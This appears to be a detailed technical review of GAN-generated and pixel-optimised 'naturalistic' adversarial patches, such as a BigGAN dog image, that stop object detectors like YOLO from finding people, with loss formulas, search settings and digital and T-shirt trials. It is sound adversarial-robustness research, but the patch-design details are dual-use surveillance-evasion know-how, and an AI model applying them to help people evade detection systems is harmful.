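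The search starts from 120 random draws from a standard normal distribution. At each step, the generator turns the code into a patch, and the detector locates the people in eight training photographs. The program pastes the patch over each person's clothes, at about 20% of the size of the bounding box. It then runs the detector on the edited photographs and computes the loss

$$L(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\Big[D^{\,j}_{\text{obj}}(I'_i)\,D^{\,j}_{\text{person}}(I'_i)\Big]+0.1\,\mathrm{TV}\big(G(z)\big).$$

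Here *I′ᵢ* is the *i*-th edited photograph and *N* is the number of photographs in the batch. The two *D* terms are the objectness and the "person" probability of box *j*, and TV is the total variation of the patch.

The search uses only the highest product in each photograph. Suppose one box has an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" probability of 0.95, and another has 0.8 and 0.9. Their products are 0.855 and 0.72, so the search lowers the first box's product until it drops below 0.72, and then starts lowering the second's. Hu and colleagues ignore the other boxes to save time. In a photograph of a crowd, each step therefore targets only the most confidently detected person.

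The photographs come from the INRIA Person dataset, which has 614 training images and 288 test images. The search makes 1,000 passes through the training images in batches of eight, or about 77,000 updates. Each update uses the gradient from one batch, but all the updates adjust the same latent code, so the search produces a single patch for everyone.

The loss doesn't measure whether the patch still looks like a dog. Its total-variation term discourages noise, but otherwise the patch's appearance depends on the generator and on which latent codes the search may use.

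### One update with three coordinates

After each step, the program resets any entry of the code that has gone past the limit *τ*:

$$z\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(z-\eta\,\nabla L(z),\,-\tau,\,\tau\big),$$

where *η* is the step size. The paper prints a plus sign in front of the gradient. The gradient points towards higher loss, however, and the aim is to minimise the loss, so the update has to subtract it.

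For example, a code might have three entries, *z* = (0.8, −1.9, 0.3), with a gradient of (−0.2, 0.3, 0.1), a step size of 1 and a limit of 2. Subtracting the gradient gives (1.0, −2.2, 0.2). The second entry is now below −2, so the program resets it to −2.0, and the new code is (1.0, −2.0, 0.2).

To a first approximation, the loss changes by the sum of each entry's movement times its gradient. The unclipped step would have lowered the loss by 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.14. Clipping cuts the second entry's movement from 0.3 to 0.1 and its contribution from 0.09 to 0.03, so the loss falls by 0.08. In this example, the limit removes almost half of the reduction in loss. With the plus sign as printed, the unclipped step would have raised the loss by 0.14.

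The actual experiments use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry's step according to its recent gradients. With Hu and colleagues' learning rate of 0.01, an entry usually moves by about 0.01 or less per update. An entry that starts near zero would therefore need roughly 5,000 updates in the same direction to reach their default limit of *τ* = 50. That is possible in a run of 77,000 updates, although the program also lowers the learning rate when progress stalls.

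### Are codes near the origin more realistic?

The argument for the box is that the normal distribution has a high density around the origin. The density there is *e*⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, times the density at an ordinary draw of 120 numbers, but a random draw practically never lands near the origin.

The square of a standard normal number averages 1, so a code of 120 such numbers has a squared length of about 120 and a length of about √120 ≈ 10.95. The length varies little, and about 95% of draws fall between 9.5 and 12.3. *Diamond in the rough* (2021), a paper on improving GAN pictures by moving through latent space, notes that the variance of the length approaches ½ as the number of entries grows. The draws therefore form a thin shell around an almost empty interior, as *Improving the Generation of VAEs with High Dimensional Latent Spaces* (2025) also explains.

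The interior is empty because it has so little room. The density is about 3 × 10¹⁹ times higher for codes of length 5.475 than for codes of length 10.95. But the surface area of a 120-dimensional sphere grows with the 119th power of its radius, so there is 2¹¹⁹, or about 7 × 10³⁵, times as much room at the longer length. Multiplying density by room makes the longer length about 10¹⁶ times as likely.

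BigGAN trained on codes from the shell, so the frequency of codes in training gives no reason to expect its best pictures near the origin. The box is also an odd way to select typical codes, as a few values of *τ* show:

| Limit *τ* | Share of normal draws with all 120 entries inside | Length of the longest code allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁻²⁰ | 10.95 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 21.9 |
| 3 | 72% | 32.9 |
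| 4 | 99.2% | 43.8 |
| 50 | practically 100% | 548 |

At *τ* = 1, the box excludes essentially every code used to train the generator. Only its corners, where every entry is 1 or −1, reach the typical length. At *τ* = 50, the box contains every ordinary draw, along with codes up to 50 times as long. A point drawn uniformly at random from this larger box has a length of about 316, roughly 29 times the usual length. The generator was trained on nothing like such a code, so if it still produces a dog from one, it has extrapolated well.

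### The truncation trick

There is still good experimental evidence for the heuristic, at least for BigGAN and small limits. Brock and colleagues resampled every entry of the latent code whose absolute value exceeded a threshold, which they call the truncation trick. As they lowered the threshold from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0.04, individual pictures became better but more alike, until the pictures in each class were nearly identical.

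They measured the trade-off with two standard scores. The Inception Score rises when a classifier recognises the generated objects with confidence, and it hardly penalises a generator that draws the same dog every time. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and it rises, or worsens, when variety is lost. At 128-by-128 pixels, the Inception Score rose from about 99 without truncation to about 206 at its best, while the Fréchet distance rose from 8.7 to about 25.

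Truncation trades variety for realism, which suits an attacker who needs only one convincing dog, but it works only with some generators. Brock and colleagues saw saturated colours and other artefacts when they truncated the codes of some models, and only 16% of their models coped with truncation. They raised this to 60% with orthogonal regularisation, a training penalty that keeps the generator's filters from overlapping too much. This suggests that the normal distribution alone doesn't make codes near the origin realistic, because every model should then have coped.

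The experiment also tested random codes, with thresholds of 2 or less. In an attack, the optimiser picks the code for its effect on the detector, and clipping leaves entries exactly at the limit, whereas redrawing spreads them over the allowed range. The truncation results therefore support tightening a small box to get better pictures, but they are not evidence for using a box of 50.

Other searches through latent space now constrain the code's length directly. *SABLE* (2026), a method for optimising generated designs when each test is expensive, rescales every candidate code to length √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries. It cites earlier findings that codes of unusual length can spoil the decoded result, and that searching only the sphere of typical length loses little of what the generator can produce. The code's direction stays free, and it may matter most. *Aligning Latent Geometry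 for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) swapped the lengths and directions of codes from image autoencoders. Changing only the length left the decoded picture close to the original, but changing only the direction altered it almost as much as replacing the whole code. However, those lengths came from real images and were far below 29 times the typical length.

The limit also varies in meaning between papers. *Diff-NAT*, a 2026 diffusion-model attack by Yan, Zou and colleagues, applies the same clipping formula to the model's initial noise with *τ* = 0.2. Taken literally, the formula would reset about 84% of the entries in a typical noise sample.

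### Strength against six detectors

Hu and colleagues made a separate dog patch for each of six detectors and tested every patch on all six. The table shows mAP in percent, with clean images at 100%. The last row gives results for the patch of Thys and colleagues, who changed the pixels directly, without a generator to keep the patch looking natural.

| Patch, and the detector used in the search | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny | Faster R-CNN |
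|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 72.66 | 74.17 | 67.52 | 66.52 | 64.74 | 61.54 |
| Dog, YOLOv2 | 12.06 | 43.50 | 32.12 | 50.56 | 24.89 | 52.54 |
| Dog, YOLOv3 | 56.67 | 34.93 | 41.46 | 56.29 | 37.46 | 61.78 |
| Dog, YOLOv3-tiny | 31.61 | 28.81 | 10.02 | 65.13 | 18.61 | 55.08 |
| Dog, YOLOv4 | 44.27 | 56.59 | 56.61 | 22.63 | 50.04 | 59.42 |
| Dog, YOLOv4-tiny | 34.68 | 37.79 | 21.69 | 46.80 | 8.67 | 59.97 |
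| Dog, Faster R-CNN | 28.26 | 39.05 | 37.06 | 51.46 | 29.06 | 42.47 |
| Unconstrained, YOLOv2 | 2.13 | 22.51 | 8.74 | 12.89 | 3.25 | 39.41 |

The headline result is 8.67% on YOLOv4-tiny, against 64.74% for plain grey. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) tested an unoptimised, natural-looking generated patch on the same detector, and it scored 63.84%. An ordinary picture on the chest therefore lowers the score barely more than a grey square does, and nearly all of the drop from 64.74% to 8.67% comes from the search.

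The unconstrained patch scored 3.25% on YOLOv4-tiny, about five points lower than the dog, but Thys and colleagues had optimised it against YOLOv2, so this comparison understates how much realism weakens a patch. Comparing the two patches made for YOLOv2 is fairer. On YOLOv2 itself, the dog scores 12.06% and the unconstrained patch 2.13%, a difference of about ten points. On the other five detectors, the dog averages 40.7% and the unconstrained patch 17.4%, a difference of 23 points. In this comparison, realism weakens the patch more than twice as much on detectors that the search never used.

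Transfer also varies widely between pairs of detectors. The patch for YOLOv3-tiny lowers YOLOv4-tiny's score to 18.61% but leaves YOLOv4's at 65.13%, barely below its score with a grey patch. On Faster R-CNN, the only two-stage detector, the headline patch has almost no adversarial effect, scoring 59.97% against 61.54% for grey. The patch for YOLOv3 does slightly worse than grey on Faster R-CNN.

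Some pairings of patch and detector suggest that the searches stopped well short of the best available patch. On YOLOv3, the patch made for YOLOv3-tiny (28.81%) beats the patch made for YOLOv3 itself (34.93%). The Faster R-CNN patch is stronger against four of the YOLO detectors than against Faster R-CNN itself. Hu and colleagues also optimised one patch against YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4-tiny together. It scored 49.42% on YOLOv2, worse than most of the patches made without access to that detector.

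Lin and colleagues later tested the headline patch on three detectors not included in the original experiment. It scored 55.85% on Deformable DETR, compared with 68.49% for their unoptimised picture. The corresponding scores were 38.19% and 74.38% on YOLOv5-small, and 29.20% and 59.10% on YOLOv7-tiny. The patch kept most of its effect on the two YOLO models, but much less on Deformable DETR, which has a different architecture.

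The dog was a clear advance in 2021 among patches designed to look natural. Hu and colleagues compared it with an earlier method, Universal Physical Camouflage (UPC), which starts from a natural image and limits how far the patch may depart from it. UPC did no better than a grey patch on Faster R-CNN, the detector it was made for, scoring 61.87%.

### How repeatable is 8.67%?

The result of the search depends on the random code it starts from. *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) reports three searches on YOLOv4-tiny that used different starting codes and no random transformations. Their mAP averaged 14.95%, with a standard deviation of 4.44 points. The headline patch is therefore better than a typical run, and according to a footnote in the paper, Hu and colleagues had optimised the patches in the main table further. Reporting the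 best patch is reasonable for an attacker, who can run the search several times and keep the best result. The average is better for comparing two methods, since a gap of four or five points could come from the starting codes alone.

The patch's size matters even more. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues changed the patch's share of the bounding box and measured the AP of YOLOv4-tiny:

| Patch size relative to the person's box | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
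|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 95.04% | 74.60% | 36.82% | 17.27% | 5.92% | 1.64% |

A patch half the default size loses most of its effect. Some of the gain from larger patches must come from covering more of the person, but the table has no grey patches of the same sizes to measure how much. At the default size of 20%, the figure is 17.27% in this table and 8.67% in the main one, another sign of how much results vary between runs or set-ups.

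Results differ even more between laboratories. Yan and colleagues report 23.70% for the headline patch on YOLOv4-tiny, though their figures for the other five detectors match the original paper exactly. On the same detector, they report 23.15% for the patch of Lin and colleagues, compared with 8.45% in the original paper. Because both patches did about 15 points worse on this detector, Yan and colleagues probably used a different copy of YOLOv4-tiny or tested it differently.

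Reported results for the unconstrained patch also differ between papers. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) gives the original result on YOLOv2 as an AP of 25.5%, while Hu and colleagues measured 2.13% and Lin and colleagues measured 2.68%. Much of the difference may arise because Hu and colleagues, for their main table, pasted every patch facing the camera and used no random transformations in training or testing. Rankings within one table are therefore more reliable than comparisons of numbers from different papers.

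### What people thought of the dogs

To test naturalness, Hu and colleagues ran two surveys with 24 people each. In the first, participants saw three generated patches mixed with 12 from earlier attacks that had searched pixel space, and voted for each patch that looked natural to them. Among the few examples whose scores the paper shows, two of the generated patches got votes from 66.7% and 75.0% of participants, and the patch of Thys and colleagues got 8.3%. Another of the earlier patches got 50.0% although it wasn't designed to look natural, so many participants must have applied a loose standard.

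The second survey mixed six generated patches with six real images. In the example shown, all 24 people voted for a real photograph of a dog, and 15 (62.5%) voted for a generated one. With so few voters, the true figure for the generated dog could plausibly be from about 43% to 79%, but it is clearly lower than the photograph's. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to the limits of GANs at the time.

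A larger survey was much less favourable. Lin and colleagues asked 114 people to rate patches as natural or unnatural. The patch of Hu and colleagues got 14.03% positive votes, the patch of Thys and colleagues 2.63%, and real images 99.99%. Participants probably applied a higher standard in this survey because they had first seen examples of what the researchers meant by a naturalistic patch and also saw pictures from a diffusion model, which got 69.29%. Lin and colleagues were promoting their own method, but Jun-Cheng Chen co-wrote both papers, so the two groups were not simply rivals. In both surveys, the dog scored far above the unconstrained patch and far below a photograph, but the results differ on whether most people would accept it as natural.

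Hu and colleagues also made five patches whose codes had different infinity norms (the size of the largest entry), and asked ten people to rank them from most to least natural. The patches that looked less natural had larger norms and lower mAP. This is the most direct evidence that the size of the code controls the trade-off between realism and attack strength, but it is limited to one patch per norm and one detector. Changing only the starting code can shift mAP by several points, so the experiment would need several patches per norm to measure how much stronger the attack becomes for a given loss of realism.

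### Changing the animal or the generator

BigGAN can draw other subjects if the attacker changes the class. Hu and colleagues made a bulbul (a songbird) that scored 23.4% against YOLOv2, compared with 12.06% for the dog. Their penguin scored 12.57% against YOLOv3-tiny, where the dog scored 10.02%, and their peacock scored 25.16% against YOLOv4-tiny, where the dog scored 8.67%. The penguin was nearly as effective as the dog, and the other two were clearly weaker. Each bird was optimized against only one detector, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the subject from that of the detector.

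Yan and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 with a diffusion model, changing only the subject of the prompt. With the same search and picture size, the detector's AP was 24.24% for a dog, 25.35% for an astronaut on a horse, 53.88% for a cat on a windowsill and 60.11% for a field of sunflowers. The choice of subject can therefore matter more than the latent search that follows, and there is no obvious rule for which subjects work.

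Hu and colleagues' second generator was a StyleGAN2 that draws anime faces from a code of 512 numbers. Three face patches scored 36.1%, 34.34% and 40.24% on YOLOv4-tiny. These scores are at least 24 points lower than plain grey's but about four times the dog's. The faces differ from the dog in subject, resolution and training data as well as in the type of generator, so the comparison doesn't show whether StyleGAN2 itself is worse for this attack.

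The latent bound also works differently in StyleGAN2, because standard versions rescale every code to a fixed length before using it. A code and the same code divided by ten therefore give the same picture. Any code can be shrunk until it fits in the box, so the box rules out no picture, however small *τ* is. An attacker who wants to trade strength for realism in StyleGAN2 has to limit something other than the size of *z*. *Latent Variables on Spheres for Autoencoders in High Dimensions* (2019) found that this kind of rescaling makes StyleGAN less sensitive to the distribution its codes come from, which is useful for image quality.

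### Must a natural look cost strength?

Hu and colleagues argue that the trade-off between naturalness and strength is inevitable. In their account, an adversarial patch works because it contains distortions that the detector responds to by mistake. Detectors train on very large collections of photographs, so they learn to ignore distortions that occur naturally. Making a patch more natural brings it closer to what the detector ignores, which weakens it.

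Natural-looking patches are a subset of all patches, so the lowest loss among them cannot be lower than the lowest loss overall. If both searches were perfect, the best natural-looking patch could at most do as well as the best unrestricted one. There might be no gap between them if some natural-looking picture fooled the detector as well as any pattern can.

The inference that a detector trained on many photographs will ignore natural variation is less secure. Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold errors even in accurate classifiers, and more data made these errors rarer but did not eliminate them. Photographs also rarely show a picture of a dog on a person's chest, so a detector may have had few examples from which to learn to ignore one. The headline patch is evidence against a strict version of the argument, because it still looks somewhat like a dog and yet lowers YOLOv4-tiny's score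 from 64.74% to 8.67%.

In later work, Yan and colleagues agree that naturalness constraints narrow the search, but they attribute much of the lost attack strength to fixing the subject in advance. Their attack starts from the prompt "A high quality image of a dog" and searches over both the latent code and the numbers that represent the word "dog". On YOLOv3, changing only the latent code gave an AP of 56.53%, and changing both gave 22.87%. On YOLOv2, the full method reached 4.37%, compared with 12.06% for the dog of Hu and colleagues.

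Yan and colleagues asked 45 people to pick the four most natural patches from a set that included patches from earlier methods. One of the new patches got the most votes, with 75.56% of participants choosing it. The better search improved both strength and appearance, so the earlier patches had not reached the best possible combination of the two. *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems* (2021) also reports high success rates for natural-looking patches found through a GAN.

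Even so, nobody has shown that a patch can look natural without losing any attack strength. The 4.37% on YOLOv2 is still above the 2.13% that Hu and colleagues measured for the unconstrained patch, and researchers who put strength first continue to give up some realism. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes a patch that attacks several stages of a pedestrian detector at once, and identifies its limited naturalness as the thing to improve. The evidence fits a trade-off between realism and strength that exists at any given level of technique but shrinks as generators and searches improve.

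### The shirt trial

For a physical test, Hu and colleagues printed the dog picture on a cotton T-shirt at 40 by 30 centimetres. They used a 720p webcam about two metres away to film one person wearing this shirt beside another in an ordinary shirt. The two people took single steps forwards, backwards and sideways. The researchers then ran YOLOv4-tiny, the detector used in the search, on the video.

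The detector found the person in the ordinary shirt in every frame. Its recall on the person in the dog shirt was 23.80% in a laboratory, 24.49% in a living room, 38.46% in a hallway, 43.14% on a grass field and 44.33% on a balcony. The dog picture still had a large effect after being printed and filmed, but the effect was weaker outdoors. The researchers describe the outdoor settings as much more challenging.

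With a recall of 24% on video recorded at 30 frames per second, the detector still found the wearer in about seven frames of an average second. A system that reacts to a single detection would probably flag the wearer almost at once, unless the detections all fell within a few short stretches, but one that requires a person to appear in most frames would miss the wearer.

The result also depends on the detector's confidence threshold, which was 0.5. In additional trials in the *Supplemental Materials*, the patch lowered the average confidence for a wearer facing the camera indoors from 0.896 to 0.467, with a recall of 38.9%. Outdoors, it lowered the average from 0.892 to 0.501, with a recall of 50.5%. Because the lowered averages were so close to 0.5, a slightly lower threshold would probably have recovered many of the missed detections but also caused more false alarms.

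The trial did not include a shirt printed with a plain grey rectangle or an unoptimised dog, so we don't know how much of the drop was due to the search. In the digital test, a grey rectangle alone lowered mAP by about 35 points, but the photographs were varied, and some of the people in them were small or partly hidden. A plain print would probably have had less effect at two metres.

Two metres is also a favourable distance for the attacker. Zheng and colleagues printed 30 types of patch and photographed them with a phone at distances of up to nine metres. The detector's AP rose from about 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres, so the patches lost more than half their effect. Nguyen and colleagues note that a surveillance system may have several cameras with different lenses, resolutions and viewing angles, and may combine a person's face with their gait. The trial used one printed patch,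 one detector that the attacker had full access to, and one camera that the wearer mostly faced. When the wearer turned their body outdoors, the detector's recall rose to 82.4%.

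## What happens when the patch is rotated, creased or blurred

A printed patch is rarely flat, upright and fully visible to the camera. The *Supplemental Materials* report additional trials of the dog shirt in which the detector's recall was nine points higher indoors and 32 points higher outdoors when the wearer turned than when they faced the camera. Taking small steps raised recall by only three to five points. Hu and colleagues also tried such changes digitally, one at a time, to test whether including them in the search produces a more robust patch.

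### Training with and without each transformation

They tested six transformations on YOLOv4-tiny. In-plane rotation tilts the patch, out-of-plane rotation turns it sideways, and translation shifts it from its usual place on the person. The other three crease it, blur it or hide part of it. For each transformation, they made a patch by applying random versions of it during the search, then compared that patch with the headline dog patch, which was made without any transformations during its search. The supplement repeats the comparison with three starting codes per condition. The scores below are mAP in percent with the transformation applied in the test, and the last two columns give the mean and standard deviation.

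| Transformation in the test | One patch, trained without it | One patch, trained with it | Three patches, trained without it | Three patches, trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-plane rotation | 13.42 | 10.16 | 19.16 ± 4.29 | 17.46 ± 5.53 |
| Translation | 30.15 | 31.63 | 34.75 ± 3.95 | 34.48 ± 2.27 |
| Crease | 12.77 | 15.03 | 17.22 ± 3.15 | 17.83 ± 2.16 |
| Out-of-plane rotation | 26.25 | 27.77 | 32.50 ± 4.77 | 30.75 ± 2.39 |
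| Occlusion | 34.92 | 37.25 | 38.57 ± 2.64 | 30.51 ± 5.43 |
| Blur | 12.92 | 15.07 | 19.95 ± 4.99 | 18.04 ± 3.18 |
| All | 63.37 | 60.44 | – | – |

The AP is 8.67% with the headline patch untransformed. Tilting, creasing or blurring the patch raises the AP by four or five points, while turning it sideways, moving it or covering part of it raises the AP by 17 to 26 points. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because a flat picture turned by 41 degrees shows three quarters of its width. A patch that filled 20% of the person's box then fills 15%. In the size test by Hu and colleagues, that reduction alone roughly doubled the AP.

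When all the transformations are applied at once, the patch is close to useless. mAP is 63.37%, about the same as with a plain grey square and no transformations. Training with all of them lowered this only to 60.44%, and Hu and colleagues were surprised that it helped so little. They point to in-plane rotation as the exception, where training lowered mAP from 13.42% to 10.16%.

The supplement gives that exception only weak support. Averaged over three starting codes, training with rotation gains 1.7 points, much less than the spread between codes. Only occlusion has a sizeable average gain, about eight points, and even that is uncertain because it compares three patches trained with occlusion to three trained without. Hu and colleagues left blur and occlusion out of their other experiments because training with either was often unstable and produced unrealistic patches. The supplement has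 no row for all the transformations together, so the result for that combination, the most discouraging in the table, rests on a single patch per condition.

Digital tests of this kind can also overstate an attack's success. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reconstructed real scenes in 3D from many photographs, placed a fixed patch in the reconstruction and rendered it from new viewpoints. In seven scenes where they also photographed the physical patch, the attack success rates from the renderings showed 99.30% agreement with those from the photographs, compared with 93.54% for the usual method of warping a flat patch and pasting it in. The flat method was least accurate for close views from the side, where it could predict a high success rate even though the physical patch almost never worked.

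### Is the latent space too small?

Hu and colleagues suggest that the GAN's latent space may be too limited to contain a patch that withstands every transformation. Guesmi and colleagues adopted this explanation and tried to test it by changing the latent bound *τ*. They reasoned that if a tight bound leaves too little room, a looser one should give stronger patches.

On YOLOv3-tiny, patches made under the tighter bound (*τ* = 1) looked more natural but were weaker attacks than those made at *τ* = 100. Without transformations, the detector's mAP, which is lower when the attack is stronger, was 23.43% at *τ* = 1 and 13.21% at *τ* = 100. With noise, rotation and creases, it was 29.82% and 21.53%.

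But the explanation is about robustness, and for that the relevant figure is how much the transformations cost at each bound. They cost 6.4 points at *τ* = 1 and 8.3 points at *τ* = 100. A larger space therefore gave a stronger patch, but not one that coped any better with being transformed. Guesmi and colleagues ran a fuller version of the test on YOLOv3:

| Transformations in the search | *τ* = 1 | *τ* = 50 | *τ* = 100 |
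|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.81% | 47.57% | 49.67% |
| Noise, contrast and brightness | 52.55% | 48.51% | 49.60% |
| The same plus rotation | 54.05% | 50.44% | 49.99% |
| The same plus rotation and creases | 55.16% | 52.07% | 51.76% |

Here the full set of transformations weakens the patch by 2.4, 4.5 and 2.1 points, with no trend. In the first two rows, the search also ended with a weaker patch at *τ* = 100 than at *τ* = 50, even though the larger box contains every code in the smaller one and so its best patch cannot be worse. Either the search missed better patches in the larger box or the difference is chance.

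The length of the code also limits the latent space. BigGAN's code has far fewer numbers than a patch has pixel values, and loosening the bound doesn't change that. Guesmi and colleagues also attacked YOLOv3 through StyleGAN, whose code is usually about four times as long. Transformations raised mAP from 44.42% to 47.88% in one pair of runs and from 44.87% to 49.14% in another. These increases were about the same as with BigGAN, so the longer code didn't obviously make the attack more robust, though the two generators differ in many other ways.

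None of this rules the hypothesis out, but another possible explanation is that the optimiser often fails to find good patches that the generator can draw. The single-patch columns in Hu and colleagues' results suggest this. For five of the six individual transformations, the headline patch did better under the transformation than the patch trained for it. The headline patch comes from the same latent space, so each of those five searches missed at least one better patch that it could have found. The margins are only 1.5 to 2.3 points, and the headline patch had extra optimisation, but a lack of better patches in the latent space cannot explain these cases.

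Other researchers also had trouble with the search. When Guesmi and colleagues reran the method on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, some runs never converged to a natural-looking picture. *AdvART* (Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues, 2023) shows the same problem with both BigGAN and StyleGAN, where the runs that produced good and bad pictures differed only in their starting code. Lin and colleagues write that patch methods usually need a lot of hyperparameter tuning to produce a picture that is both a strong attack and inconspicuous.

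The attack creases the image after BigGAN generates it, so BigGAN's training on ordinary photographs, rather than creased prints, is not a very convincing explanation. The generator only has to produce an uncreased image of a dog whose adversarial details survive creasing. If it has never learned to produce such details, that is a more specific form of the limited-space hypothesis.

Patches made without a generator are brittle too. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DePatch*, tested several on the INRIA photographs. The patch of Thys and colleagues lowered AP to 18.55% when undisturbed, but only to 32.87% under rotation and changes of light and noise, and to 51.47% when occlusion hid a tenth of it. A patch of meaningless noise left AP at about 96% throughout. Cheng and colleagues attribute this brittleness to "self-coupling", in which the parts of a patch come to depend on one another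 because the search optimises them together, so damage to one part disables the rest.

Their remedy is to divide the patch into blocks and make a random 20% to 50% of them transparent at each step of the search, so that the remaining blocks have to work without them. The resulting patch scored 17.75% when undisturbed and 22.35% with a tenth hidden. Both patches came from pixel space, so the improvement came from a different search rather than a larger space. Whether a GAN patch would gain as much is unknown. The eight-point average gain from occlusion training suggests it might gain something, but the unrealistic pictures suggest it might also look less realistic.

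### Optimising the pixels towards a picture of a dog

Guesmi and colleagues drop the generator. Their dynamic adversarial patch (DAP) starts from random pixels, and the search pulls these towards a chosen photograph *N* while attacking the detector. The loss is

$$L(P)=L_{\text{det}}(P)+4\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|P_i-N_i|\Big)^{2}+0.5\,\mathrm{TV}(P).$$

*L*<sub>det</sub> is the detection loss of Hu and colleagues, except that it averages over the detected objects instead of taking only the highest product. The middle term is the similarity loss, the squared average difference between the patch and the photograph. The last term is total variation.

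Because the average difference is squared, small departures from the photograph add little to the loss. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an average difference of 0.3 adds 0.36, but an average of 0.05 adds only 0.01. The term depends only on the average, so the search can also reach 0.05 by changing a tenth of the pixel values by 0.5 each and leaving the rest alone. The patch stays recognisable as the photograph, but nothing makes the changed areas look natural, as a generator is meant to do.

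The search also applies rotations of up to 20 degrees, changes of scale, contrast and brightness, noise, and a model of creased cloth. To make a crease, the program picks a random point and a short random vector, and draws a line through the point along the vector. It then moves each pixel by the vector times

$$1-\frac{d^{2}}{w^{2}+h^{2}},$$

where *d* is the pixel's distance from the line and *w* and *h* are the width and height of the patch. On a 100-by-100 patch with a vector five pixels long, pixels on the line move by 5 pixels, and pixels 50 away move by about 4.4. One such crease is a gentle stretch. The program adds several, but the formula includes no shadows and no cloth folded out of sight.

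*AdvART*, from the same laboratory, uses much the same method without the crease model, and optimises the patch to resemble a piece of artwork. On YOLOv4-tiny, measuring that resemblance by mean squared difference gave an mAP of 14%, while cosine similarity gave 8.81% and a closer match to the artwork.

### Does DAP beat the GAN patch?

On untransformed images, the answer depends on the detector. The table gives mAP for patches tested on the detector used to make them.

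| Detector | Dog from BigGAN (Hu and colleagues) | Dog from pixels (DAP) | Artwork from pixels (*AdvART*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.06% | 19.51% | 20.8% |
| YOLOv3 | 34.93% | 32.63% | 15.82% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.02% | 6.54% | 34.93% (doubtful) |
| YOLOv4 | 22.63% | 24.65% | 17.7% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.67% | 16.98% | 8.81% |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.47% | 13.05% | – |

DAP is far stronger on Faster R-CNN and slightly stronger on YOLOv3 and YOLOv3-tiny, while the GAN patch is stronger on the other three. The two transfer about equally well, with DAP averaging 41.5% and the GAN patch 43.1% across the twelve pairings of different detectors among YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and their tiny versions. The doubtful entry is probably a copying error, because it belongs to a row of four scores in *AdvART* that match, to the second decimal but in a different order, the scores Hu and colleagues published for their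 YOLOv3 dog patch.

Patch size makes even these comparisons uncertain. Guesmi and colleagues tested DAP on YOLOv3-tiny at several scales and say that their 0.5 matches the size used by Hu and colleagues. DAP scored 15.44% at that scale and reached its headline 6.54% only at 0.6. If the scale refers to the side of the patch, the 0.6 patch had 44% more area than the GAN dog it beat, and it would have lost at equal size. The same two scores also appear in the crease test as the results with and without creases, so one of the tables may be wrong.

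The crease test is where DAP seems to win decisively:

| Detector | GAN dog, flat | GAN dog, creased | DAP, flat | DAP, creased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 34.93% | 77.37% | 32.63% | 37.70% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.02% | 69.20% | 6.54% | 15.44% |

Creasing removes the GAN patch's effect, leaving it slightly worse than the plain grey squares of Hu and colleagues. But DAP had been trained with creases, and the GAN dog patch had not. Guesmi and colleagues did train GAN patches with noise, rotation and creases for their test of *τ*, and on YOLOv3 the one at *τ* = 50 reached 52.07%. If the two tests are comparable, the difference in training accounts for about 25 points of the 40-point gap between the creased patches, leaving about 14 that could come from the difference between pixels and latent codes.

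The results also depend on how creasing is modelled. In the test by Hu and colleagues, creasing the headline patch raised YOLOv4-tiny's mAP by only four points, so the creasing in the later paper must be much harsher.

DAP's strength also varies with the photograph it imitates. On YOLOv3-tiny, a bicycle patch scored 18.43% flat and 24.05% creased, while a cat patch scored 42.67% and 50.05%. The cat patch was weak despite the extra freedom of pixel space, although creasing weakened it by only about seven points.

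For a physical test, Guesmi and colleagues photographed a person holding each patch printed on paper, in 100 samples that varied in distance, angle and light. On YOLOv3-tiny, the person escaped detection in 75% of cases with DAP and 30% with the GAN dog. After the researchers crumpled the paper, the figures were 65% and 20%. On YOLOv7 they were 52% and 18%. The text of the paper gives detection rates of 35% and 45% for DAP on YOLOv3-tiny, which would make its success rates 65% and 55%, still well above the GAN dog's.

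Each patch lost ten points when crumpled, so this trial doesn't confirm that creases are a special weakness of GAN patches. The GAN dog was already failing on flat paper. The difference between methods was smaller in *AdvART*'s T-shirt test on YOLOv4-tiny, where the artwork succeeded 72% of the time and the GAN dog 55%. The recalls in Hu and colleagues' own shirt trial on the same detector correspond to success rates between 56% and 76%. The physical evidence favours the pixel patches, but all the direct comparisons come from the researchers who designed the pixel patches.

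### When transformations make the picture better

Transformations do not always spoil a generated picture. In *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022) tried to generate daisy patches that could be used to attack YOLOv3. Their task was harder in one way, because the patch had a fixed position in the image and had to hide objects around it from the detector, as well as any it covered.

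With BigGAN and no transformations, the patch turned completely black after 7,000 passes, though it still hid a person standing beside it. A smaller generator, trained on flower photographs, also darkened steadily. When the researchers added random noise and random changes of brightness and contrast during the search, the BigGAN patch looked like a daisy again, with a field-like background. The patch had probably turned black because the search reached codes that the generator could not handle, and the colour changes somehow prevented this. Blur and occlusion had the opposite effect for Hu and colleagues, so the kind of transformation evidently matters more than the number.

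To test patches across many images, they trained each patch on 1,101 photographs and measured the AP for people on 45 others. They also reran the published code of Hu and colleagues with the class set to daisy.

| Patch | AP for "person" |
|---|---|
| None | 80.3% |
| Black square | 55.2% |
| BigGAN daisies with colour transformations (two patches) | 39.3% and 32.0% |
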